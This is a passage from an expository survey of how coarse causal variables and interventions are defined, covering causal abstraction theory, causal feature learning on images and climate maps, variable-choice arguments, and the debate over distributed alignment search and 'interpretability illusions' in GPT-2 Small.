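If every change is permitted, the effect is determinate only if all the βi are equal, which is proportional aggregation again. If every unit must change by the same amount, the effect is always determinate and equals the weighted average of the βi. Huang illustrates this with two units of equal weight whose effects are 2 and 0, and three ways to lower their mean by 1. Lowering both units by 1 lowers the mean outcome by 1. Lowering only the first unit, by 2, lowers the mean outcome by 2. Lowering only the second unit, by 2, leaves the mean outcome unchanged.

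Many cases lie between these extremes. With three equally weighted units whose effects are 2, 0 and 1, the effect is determinate if the first two always change together, even if the third changes freely. The first two have an average effect of 1, the same as the third, so b = 1.

A uniform shift has a clear meaning in Huang's setting, where the units are measurements of one quantity in different places, but not for calories. Adding one gram of each nutrient adds 17 calories, more than half of them from fat. If we add equal calories of each nutrient instead, only a third come from fat. The analyst has to choose the scale, as with the right-angle rule for network activations.

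Zone effects also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose four equally weighted units have effects of 2, 2, 0 and 0. If the boundary separates the responsive units from the others, the two zones have effects of 2 and 0 under uniform shifts. If each zone contains one responsive and one unresponsive unit, both zones have an effect of 1. The average over the whole region is 1 in both cases, but only the first division shows that some units respond and others don't.

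### Writing the rule into the model

Theories of causal abstraction can include the realisation rule in the link between the detailed model and the coarse one. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, this link has a measurement function, which computes each coarse variable from the detailed ones, and an intervention kernel, which gives a probability distribution over settings of the detailed variables for each value of a coarse variable.

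For example, many combinations of molecular speeds give a room the same temperature. Rubenstein and colleagues' approach can exclude impossible ones, such as a single molecule moving extremely fast while the rest keep their original speeds. A kernel can also make some of the remaining combinations more probable than others, which matters if people can change the temperature only by adjusting a few air conditioners.

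To measure the error of a simplification, the analyst draws a detailed intervention from the kernel, runs the detailed model and computes the coarse variables. The analyst then compares their distribution with the simpler model's prediction. The error is the largest discrepancy over all sets of coarse variables that someone might intervene on. If the analyst simplifies a model in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the two steps' errors.

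The comparison averages over the kernel, so the error can be zero even when one coarse intervention covers detailed interventions with very different effects. In the invented cholesterol example, a kernel that reproduces the population's mix of high HDL and high LDL would give no error. A small error therefore supports using the coarse variable with that kernel, but not for someone who raises total cholesterol in a different way.

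Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, treat a coarse intervention as a random choice among its realisations, each with the probability with which it normally occurs given the direct causes of the variable. Most definitions of abstraction assume what they call the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same effects on later variables. Reducing an image or a text to a few numbers will usually violate this condition if the discarded information affects anything downstream. Their rule allows such "lossy" variables.

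In their example, two insurance companies offer three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The companies approve 90 per cent of claims under plan 1 but only 10 per cent under plan 2, so "give the customer a cheap plan" has no single effect. Plan 1 makes up 80 per cent of the cheap plans the first company sells and 20 per cent of those the second sells. Cheap plans therefore have an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The overall rate depends on the companies' market shares. It is 0.596 if the first company has 70 per cent of customers, and 0.5 if it has half.

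Xia and Bareinboim also considered choosing the plan with the highest or lowest approval rate, but this seemed arbitrary to them. They considered giving each customer the plan they would have had anyway, but this doesn't work for people who would have had the expensive plan. Their own rule covers a narrower case than its wording suggests, since it describes what happens if the companies keep choosing between the cheap plans as they do now. A law requiring cheap plans might change how the companies choose.

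The coarse variable also changes the causal diagram. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into a single cheap plan, customers on that plan have different approval rates at different companies, so the coarse model needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Someone who read this arrow as a direct effect might conclude that one company treats claims more generously, when it only sells a better cheap plan.

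Leaving out the arrow also causes errors. Xia and Bareinboim tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, which they reduced to a single light-or-dark variable. A model without the arrow could not learn the correct effect. With the arrow, the error fell with more data and was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

### Does obesity have an effect on mortality?

*Lost in Aggregation* credits the statistician Donald Rubin with the assumption that the method of treatment does not matter, which he required in 1986 for estimating a causal effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele isolated this assumption in 2009 under the name treatment variation irrelevance.

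Researchers disagree about what follows when the assumption fails. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman criticised studies that compare death rates at different levels of BMI. A person can reach the same BMI through diet or exercise, but the risk of death may differ depending on the method. They argued that a study therefore has to specify the intervention to estimate a well-defined effect. Leaving it unspecified also makes it harder to correct for confounding, because the factors to adjust for depend on the intervention. They recommended studying specific interventions, such as changes in diet or exercise.

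Judea Pearl rejected this conclusion, for example in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019). He argued that do(BMI = 25) takes its meaning from the causal model, whether or not anyone can carry it out. If exercise also strengthens the heart, the model should contain a separate route from exercise to survival. Diet and exercise would then affect survival differently because of their side effects, but the effect of BMI itself could still be well defined. Knowing that effect would also help predict the results of real interventions that work partly through BMI.

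Pearl's argument deals well with side effects. Smoking can lower a person's weight and also damage the lungs, and a model can represent the two effects separately. The argument is less convincing when the same change in a variable can happen in different ways. Two people of the same height may each lose ten kilograms, one of fat and the other of muscle. The muscle loss is how the second person lost weight, not a side effect of it. An analyst who draws a single arrow from BMI to mortality assumes that this difference does not matter, which is treatment variation irrelevance in another form.

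If the model instead includes fat and muscle and defines BMI from them, BMI has no separate mechanism for an intervention to replace, so do(BMI = 25) again needs a realisation rule. Pearl's definition gives an exact answer within a given model, but whether a real diet or drug would have that effect is an empirical question. Jørgensen and colleagues' result rules out using the model itself to determine which actions count as interventions.

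Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a city that wants to reduce traffic on one road. A strict speed limit may send drivers onto other roads, whereas better public transport would not, so the same reduction on the first road has different effects elsewhere.

They also consider a person's day, in which the hours of work, exercise, sleep and other activities must add up to 24. An extra hour of work has to replace something else, so no experiment can separate its effect on health from the effect of losing, say, an hour of sleep. Here the total is fixed and the ambiguity is in changing one of the parts, because "work one more hour" does not specify which other activity loses the hour.

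### When the direction of causation depends on the actions

So far, the choice of realisation has changed the size or sign of an effect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that it can also change which variable is the cause. In their four-variable system, X1 determines Y1 (Y1 = X1) and Y2 determines X2 (X2 = Y2). The analyst observes only the average of X1 and X2 and the average of Y1 and Y2.

| Action | Change in the X average | Change in the Y average |
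|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 by 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise X2 by 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise Y1 by 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise Y2 by 2 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who can act only on X1 and Y1 finds that changing the X average changes the Y average, but not the reverse, and concludes that X causes Y. Someone who can act only on X2 and Y2 has equally good evidence that Y causes X. The detailed system is the same in both cases and contains no ambiguity, but the causal direction between the averages depends on which actions are available.

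Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causal direction by a list of elementary actions. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation. They apply this to an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or vice versa, or may add or remove a red ball. Swaps change the number of blue balls but preserve the total, so the number of red balls still equals the same total minus the number of blue balls. Adding or removing a red ball changes this relation but not the number of blue balls. By their definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls.

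If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the same definition would reverse the direction, even though the swaps would be identical. So whether a swap counts as an intervention on the blue balls or the red ones depends on what else the player can do. Janzing and Garrido Mejia concede that this may be worrying, but they see no way around it when examining the system's physical workings does not show which variable an action changes.

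## Images and climate maps: learning variables from fine-grained data

The repairs for calories and schooling keep the analyst's variable and add a rule for how its parts change. Causal feature learning instead builds a new variable from fine-grained data, such as the pixels of an image. It groups together all states that have the same effect on a chosen outcome, and each group becomes one value of the variable. The analyst still chooses the data and the outcome, but the effects of the states determine the variable.

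### Grouping images by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain the method with small black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The outcome Y is a behaviour that the image can trigger in a person, an animal or a neuron. A horizontal bar makes Y more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on Y but still predicts it, because a hidden condition H both produces vertical bars and makes Y more likely.

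To separate causes from predictors, they define a micro-level manipulation, man(x), which changes the pixels to image x and leaves everything else, including H, as it was. The probability of Y after a manipulation averages over the hidden condition as it normally occurs:

P(Y | man(x)) = Σh P(Y | x, h) P(h)

The probability of Y among images that occur naturally uses different weights, because some hidden conditions accompany image x more often than others:

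P(Y | x) = Σh P(Y | x, h) P(h | x)

The causal partition puts images x1 and x2 in the same class when P(Y | man(x1)) = P(Y | man(x2)). The observational partition does so when P(Y | x1) = P(Y | x2).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose H holds half the time and an image contains a vertical bar exactly when H holds. If the image has a horizontal bar, Y has probability .8. If it does not, Y has probability .5 when H holds and .1 when H does not.

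| Image | P(Y \| x) | Observational class | P(Y \| man(x)) | Causal class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | .1 | 1 | .3 | A |
| Vertical bar only | .5 | 2 | .3 | A |
| Horizontal bar only | .8 | 3 | .8 | B |
| Both bars | .8 | 3 | .8 | B |

Drawing a vertical bar on an empty image does not change H, so the probability of Y stays at (.1 + .5) / 2 = .3. The four images therefore fall into three observational classes but only two causal ones. The learned variable C has two values, which here indicate whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

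### What the Causal Coarsening Theorem saves

Manipulating every possible image would take far too many experiments, whereas observed rates are often easy to collect. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, images in the same observational class also belong to the same causal class, except in special cases. A researcher can therefore obtain the causal partition by merging observational classes. In the table, merging classes 1 and 2 is enough.

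The researcher then needs only one experiment to label every member of an observational class. In the table, this means three experiments instead of four, but the reduction can be much larger for real images, because a single observational class can contain an enormous number of them.

The exceptions involve numerical coincidences. If images with only a vertical bar led to Y 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, they would join observational class 3, but their effect on Y, P(Y | man(x)), would be .45, compared with .8 for the other two images in the class. Chalupka and colleagues also construct a case in which neither partition is a coarsening of the other.

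How rare these exceptions are depends on what the theorem holds fixed. The original version states that almost all models with a given observational partition obey the rule. This is too strong, because two equal observed rates impose one equation on a model, and most models that satisfy it still give the two images different effects.

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) restates a 2017 version of the theorem that avoids the problem. This version fixes the causal partition and a grouping of inputs that are equally likely under every hidden condition. Unequal effects then almost never produce equal observed rates, so a researcher who finds equal rates can infer equal effects, provided there is some real chance that the two inputs work through the same mechanism. The Faithfulness assumption raised a similar question about whether an exact equality has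 a structural reason. In a talk on the theorem, Eberhardt also lists an assumption of no causal feedback, meaning that the outcome must not influence the input.

### Why the effect is determinate

The operation do(C = c) means changing the image to one in class c. In the 2014 paper, the new image must also keep any merely predictive feature, such as the vertical bar, unchanged. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, drop this requirement and allow any image in the class. The effect on Y is the same either way, because all images in a class have the same P(Y | man(x)) by definition. Applied to HDL and LDL in the invented cholesterol example, the method would put the two ways of reaching a medium total in different classes, because their risks differ.

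The effect is well defined only as a probability across the population. Suppose one image makes half of all viewers press a button, and another image makes only the other half press it. Each image has a .5 probability of causing a press, so they belong to the same class, although every viewer responds differently to the two. If viewers of the first kind made up 70 per cent of the population, the probabilities would become .7 and .3, and the class would split. A learned variable can therefore stop being well defined when the population changes, even if each person reacts as before.

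### Tests with bars, neurons and digits

Chalupka and colleagues first tested the method on computer-generated images with bars and random noise. They trained a neural network to predict an image's causal class, then searched for the smallest change that would move an image into the other class. They used a simulation of the known causal model to check whether each altered image had the intended effect, and added the results to the training data. Almost 40 per cent of the alterations failed in the first round, compared with about 6 per cent after twenty rounds. The final system added or removed horizontal bars and ignored the vertical ones.

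The search for the smallest change is a realisation rule and, like the right-angle rule for activations, depends on how the analyst measures distance. Chalupka and colleagues describe the search as a heuristic for leaving predictive features unchanged, but it does not check that they stay the same.

Their second test used handwritten digits and human judgements. Ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images per round, either to turn another digit into the target or to make the target no longer look like itself. Five people labelled each altered image, and the majority decided its label. The error fell over successive rounds, while the changes grew larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes. In the early rounds, an alteration could change the network's classification without changing how people labelled the image, so the learned variable differed from the real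 cause of their judgements until the experiments corrected it.

The 2016 paper allows the outcome to be fine-grained too, and puts two outcomes in the same class if they are equally likely after every manipulation. It simulates 100 neurons viewing 10,000 images, 2,500 of each of the four types. A horizontal bar causes a pulse of activity in half of the neurons, and a vertical bar causes a 30-hertz rhythm in the same neurons, each with probability .8. The remaining neurons show a different rhythm half the time, whatever the image.

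Chalupka and colleagues recovered four image classes and four response classes, with probabilities close to the true ones. Sorting the recordings by overall similarity would have split each response class in two, depending on whether the unrelated neurons were in rhythm.

Only the digit study tested manipulations on people. The bar and neuron studies simulated manipulations of systems whose causes the researchers had specified, so they show that the method can find causes that are already known.

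### El Niño without experiments

El Niño is a recurring warming of the eastern Pacific when the usual winds from the east weaken, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The US weather agency NOAA defines El Niño as a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one region of the ocean. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, asked whether the method would find these states without being given the definition.

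Their data were 13,140 maps of east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014 and the same number of maps of sea surface temperature. Each map was a weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points. They trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map of the same week, and grouped wind maps with similar predictions into one wind state. They then grouped temperature maps by how common similar maps were under each wind state. They chose to look for four states of each variable.

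The table gives the probability of each temperature state under each wind state. The wind directions describe differences from the average, and "cold" and "warm" refer to the waters off the American coast.

| Wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
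| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The researchers named the states afterwards. NOAA's region was at least 0.5°C warmer than normal in about three quarters of the maps in the state they called El Niño, and at least 0.5°C cooler than normal in about 85 per cent of those in the La Niña state.

Chalupka and colleagues then repeated the analysis with between 2 and 16 states. Two or three were too few to pick out El Niño and La Niña clearly. With more states, the best-matching groups became smaller and purer, each lying inside the previous one. The data therefore supported the two phenomena but did not fix how finely to divide them. Ordinary clustering of the temperature maps, which ignores the wind, did not identify El Niño and La Niña more precisely than the paper's method at any number of states from 4 to 16. When the researchers shuffled the weeks to break the link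 between wind and temperature, all the wind states predicted the same temperatures, and no group matched El Niño or La Niña.

This study uses only observational data, so its classes are observational. Chalupka and colleagues still claim that, by the Causal Coarsening Theorem, two wind patterns in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature variable. The theorem does not apply here because it excludes feedback, and they acknowledge that sea temperature also changes the wind through air pressure. The algorithm is also approximate. It compares average predicted temperatures, so it would merge two wind patterns that lead to the same average temperature but different ranges. Chalupka and colleagues suggest switching the wind state in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely, which would test the causal claim, though only in simulation.

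### Job training and newspapers

Huang and colleagues applied the method to data from a US programme that had randomly assigned people to job training. The inputs were training, age and years of education, and the outcome was the change in income. When the method divided participants into two groups, one consisted mainly of younger people who had received training and the other of older people who had not. Most participants under 20 fell into the first group whether or not they had received training, which suggests that training made little difference to their incomes. In a standard regression, too, older participants gained significantly more from training.

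The random assignment supports conclusions about training but not about age. Younger and older participants may differ in many other ways, so moving a person into the other group has a known effect only if that means giving or withholding training.

Their second example was an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the liberal-leaning *Washington Post*, one to the conservative-leaning *Washington Times*, or neither. The original analysis estimated that both newspapers made readers' views more liberal, but neither effect was statistically significant. Huang and colleagues replaced background variables such as age, gender and voting history with the learned groups. They still estimated that the *Post* made views more liberal, but now estimated that the *Times* made them more conservative. Changing the variables therefore reversed the direction of the *Times* estimate,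 although that estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

The theorem assumes discrete outcomes, but income is continuous, so Huang and colleagues divide it into intervals and treat two inputs as equivalent if they give the same probability for every interval. The learned variable therefore depends on the intervals. Two kinds of training might be equally likely to raise income by up to $5,000 a year, but one might usually add $500 and the other $4,500. They would count as equivalent if the analyst used a single interval for all gains up to $5,000, but not if the analyst divided that range.

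### The price of letting effects decide

The variable also depends on which outcome the researcher studies. In the neuron simulation, a researcher who cares only about the pulse needs a variable with two values, horizontal bar present or absent, while one who cares about the whole response needs four values. "Vertical bar present" has a determinate effect on the rhythm but is an ambiguous manipulation for the pulse, which has probability .8 if the image also contains a horizontal bar and 0 if it does not.

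There may also be no useful simplification. If every image had a slightly different effect, every class would contain one image, and the learned variable would be as detailed as the pixels. Chalupka and colleagues accept that exact groupings are rare among all possible systems, but argue that scientists who discuss large-scale causes already assume such groupings hold at least approximately.

Huang and colleagues prove that an approximate grouping always exists, but only in a weak sense. For most pairs of an input class and an outcome class, any sizeable subsets of the two classes have nearly the same average relation as the full classes. A few inputs could still have very different effects from the rest of their class, so the result does not make an intervention's effect determinate.

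The definition also doesn't require a class to match a human concept. The classes in the bar example have simple names because the researchers built the example that way. For El Niño, they could compare the groups with an existing definition. A class of neural network activations might contain thousands of patterns with nothing in common except their effect on one output, and a researcher who labelled it "positive sentiment" would be adding a claim that the method had not tested.

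### Can data determine the right variables?

The fine-grained states, the outcome and the effect of every manipulation together determine a unique causal partition. But this partition yields only one variable, and researchers usually want several variables to describe a system. The four classes of image in the neuron simulation can be described equally well by the variables "horizontal bar present" and "vertical bar present" or by "horizontal bar present" and "exactly one bar present".

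Chalupka and colleagues choose between such descriptions by requiring each smaller variable to have a determinate effect on some part of the outcome. "Exactly one bar present" fails this test for the pulse because the bar could be horizontal or vertical. But they note that in almost all possible systems no smaller variables pass, so the test works only where the system contains separate mechanisms.

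Spirtes shows how far the problem extends when nobody has settled the variables in advance. Two particles on a line have positions P1 and P2, and each stays where it is unless someone moves it. We can describe the same system with

C = 2P1 + P2

D = P1 + 2P2

Neither description loses information, since anyone who knows C and D can calculate both positions. The table shows two actions, each starting from P1 = 2 and P2 = 3.

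| Action | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P1 to 0 and leave P2 alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4 and leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

As with total cholesterol, whether an action changes one variable or two depends on which variables the model contains. Here the two descriptions are symmetrical, because changing one variable in either description looks like a coordinated change to two variables in the other.

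The descriptions can also lead to different causal conclusions. If the positions are independent and equally variable, C and D have a correlation of .8, although neither causes the other and no hidden variable causes both. A researcher who measured only C and D would normally infer some causal connection between them.

Frederick Eberhardt's 2016 paper *Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear causal models in general. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before it. Although "grue" sounds artificial, someone who grew up with it and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define green. Eberhardt asks whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help to choose between equivalent sets of variables.

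Simplicity can sometimes help us choose between sets of variables. In another of Spirtes's examples, A causes B and B does not affect A. If we replace them with 2A + B and A + 2B, the equations for the settled system contain a loop in which each new variable depends on the other. Most researchers would prefer the original pair, with its single arrow. But two pairs can also be equally simple. If the two positions are independent and have the same normal distribution, their sum and difference are independent too, and each stays constant until someone changes it.

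Experiments don't necessarily settle the choice of variables, since someone who sees the particles go from (2, 3) to (0, 4) could record either a joint change to both positions or a single change to C.

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, counts Woodward among those who require a cause to have well-defined interventions, which total cholesterol does not. Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying that effect. This criterion therefore depends on the outcome, as the causal partition does.

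Woodward has also argued for proportionality, the principle that a cause should include just enough detail to account for its effect. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the light was red" explains the pecking better than "the light was scarlet". The causal partition is close to a formal version of this idea, because it is the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that proportionality can justify preferring high-level variables. Part of the difficulty is that whether a variable counts as proportional depends on which alternatives it is compared with, and the analyst chooses those too.

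Another criterion in this literature is stability, meaning that a causal relation should still hold when background conditions change. Causal feature learning does not ensure stability, as the two groups of button-pressing viewers show. An analyst who wants a stable variable may have to use finer classes than the current population requires.

### Discovering variables inside a network

Causal feature learning needs an outcome, and tests of causal abstraction need a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to do without either in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They assume that the units of a system influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor is a function of some units and helps determine the values of others. If 50 earlier units affect 50 later ones through a single factor, that factor replaces 2,500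 arrows between individual units.

They prove that the factors form a valid causal abstraction of the units. To recover the factors from data, they add the anchor assumption, under which each factor has at least one unit that feeds into no other factor and at least one unit that no other factor influences. With enough information about which units affect which, only one way to connect the factors to the units is then possible, apart from how the analyst numbers the factors.

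Anchors, the units that feed only one factor, also affect whether an intervention on a factor is well defined. Most units may feed several factors, so changing one unit to set a factor may disturb others. Changing an anchor avoids this. If two anchors for the same factor can set it to the same value, using either one has the same effect on every later unit, because all of their influence passes through that factor.

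Without further assumptions, any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well. If each factor is a linear function of the units that feed it, and the other conditions hold, only its scale and zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Even then, an instruction such as "raise the factor by 1" has no fixed meaning until the analyst chooses a scale.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems with known factors. In 13 set-ups with linear relations into the factors, out of them, or both, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Mixtures of the true factors also correlate with them, however. In the six set-ups reported in detail, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, while random mixtures scored between 0.64 and 0.70. The method therefore usually found more than a mixture of the true factors,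 but in the weakest case the difference was only 0.05.

They also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and searched for three factors among each network's 96 internal units. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a 0-to-1 measure of dependence, the learned factors averaged 0.72 for concepts relevant to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The networks may have used a shortcut that works only for numbers of this size, or the method may have missed the relevant factor.

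The theory requires the analyst to know the correct number of factors. The choice of three was a guess about how the networks solve the task, so the search relied partly on a human hypothesis. Saulus and colleagues compared the factors with concepts only by correlation. They leave for future work a test of whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as the learned model predicts.

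## Name position in GPT-2: an edit that works through an unused pathway

Saulus and colleagues looked for a network's variables first and left interventions for later. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reverses this order. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, and an optimiser searches for the part of an activation that, when patched, gives the results the hypothesis predicts.

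### Learning which direction to patch

Suppose the hypothesis contains a variable with two values. DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a direction v of length 1 that carries this variable. It runs the network on a source input and a target input, whose activations are s and t, and gives the target the source's component along v:

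t + (v·s − v·t)v

Training adjusts v to raise the probability of the output the hypothesis predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. If a variable needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the axes and patches the first few new coordinates. A separate problem is that alignment maps more flexible than rotations can fit almost any algorithm.

In the original experiments, the researchers found perfect alignments for two variables, simple equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). But they could divide the entailment representation further, into representations of the words themselves, so a perfect score didn't settle which description fit the network better.

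In 2023, the indirect object task became the main test of what DAS finds. A language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does this. At the last word, four attention heads (components that move information between positions) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name and copy it.

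The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups of heads and transforms the activation at each position separately. Wang and colleagues found that this MLP did not contribute significantly to the task.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) nevertheless used DAS to look for name position in that MLP layer. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. If the edit changes the position signal, the later heads should copy the wrong name, John.

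### Two ways to set x in a toy network

Makelov and colleagues first explain what can go wrong in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden layer are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out of it are (0, 2, 1), so an input x gives

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The network copies its input, apparently through the third unit. The table shows the result of patching from input 3 into input 1.

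| Edit | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Patch the whole hidden layer | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone does not change the output, but patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines them, has the same effect as patching h3. The source's component along this direction is 3/√2 and the target's is 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, raising both h1 and h2 by 1. Since h2 has an output weight of 2, the output rises by 2.

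Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected, because no value of h1 changes the output. They call h2 dormant, which means that giving it values from other ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output substantially. Here h2 is 0 on every input, so patching never changes it, although setting it to 1 would add 2 to the output.

An edit along the combined direction changes the dormant part in proportion to the difference in the disconnected part. If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the change is cos α × sin α times that difference. The change is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference.

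An analyst could describe either edit as "set x to 3". On ordinary inputs, h3 and h1 + h2 both equal x, so either could serve as the concept variable. After the first edit, h3 is 3 but h1 + h2 is still 1. After the second, h1 + h2 is 3 but h3 is still 1. Which edit set x to 3 therefore depends on which variable the analyst chose, and the output can't be used to decide between them because it is 3 in both cases.

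Makelov and colleagues regard h3 as faithful to the network's computation and the combined direction as an illusion, but they admit that the distinction is artificial in this example. The same hidden layer has another set of axes at right angles to one another:

d1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d2 = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d3 = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

On an input x, the coordinates along these axes are x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the output is √2 times the first coordinate plus √3 times the third. In this description, the supposedly illusory direction d1 carries the signal, while d2 is disconnected and d3 is dormant. The original third unit is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. As with Spirtes's two particles, nothing in the system favors one description over the other.

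They argue that such a reason exists in real language models, because a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, so mixing them would make explanations more complicated. The patching results alone do not rule out the rotated description, so this argument relies on a preference for simple explanations and on treating components as natural units.

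### The results in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logarithm of the model's odds of the right name over the wrong one. It averaged about 3.5 before any edit, or odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing it by 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger reduction makes the model favour the wrong name. They tested on names, objects and sentence templates absent from DAS's training data.

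| What the edit replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

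Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, but patching one direction within the layer cut the logit difference by almost half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect.

The MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that produces only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect anything later. The learned direction had a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a connected part of length 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the toy example. The disconnected part also separated the two name orders more clearly than the connected part did.

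Later components can together read every direction in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues defined disconnected directions more narrowly, as those that the three main name-copying heads could not read. Removing the disconnected part of the learned residual-stream direction made little difference. The learned direction also closely resembled the one to which those heads were most sensitive, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it. These findings give much stronger support than the patch's success alone for the claim that GPT-2 normally uses the direction.

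The researchers also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the random layer's activations, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction trained on the real layer did. Random weights contain nothing that GPT-2 has learned about names, so a large effect cannot show that a layer has learned to represent name position.

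Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an MLP layer lies between a component that writes a concept to the residual stream and one that reads it. The layer's activations will vary with the concept, and its output matrix can usually reach the direction that the later component reads. DAS can find a subspace that combines these two properties even if the layer plays no part in the task. The problem persists in larger subspaces. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent, but by only 17 per cent after the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

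They found a similar pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that a small edit to the layer's weights can have the same effect as such a patch. This may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

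### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They see the unexpected edits as discoveries about how networks represent information across many units.

They first tested h3, the supposedly faithful unit of the toy network, by removing the disconnected part. Only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the original effect remains, so by this test h3 is an illusion too.

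The 20 per cent figure for h3 depends on leaving its connected part at its reduced length. Treated the same way, the "illusory" direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than h3. If the length is restored to 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, both directions keep their whole effect, because their connected parts both point along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues' footnote is therefore wrong to say that restoring the length would make the result for h3 even worse. But the test fails to identify h3 as the faithful direction with either convention, which supports their general objection.

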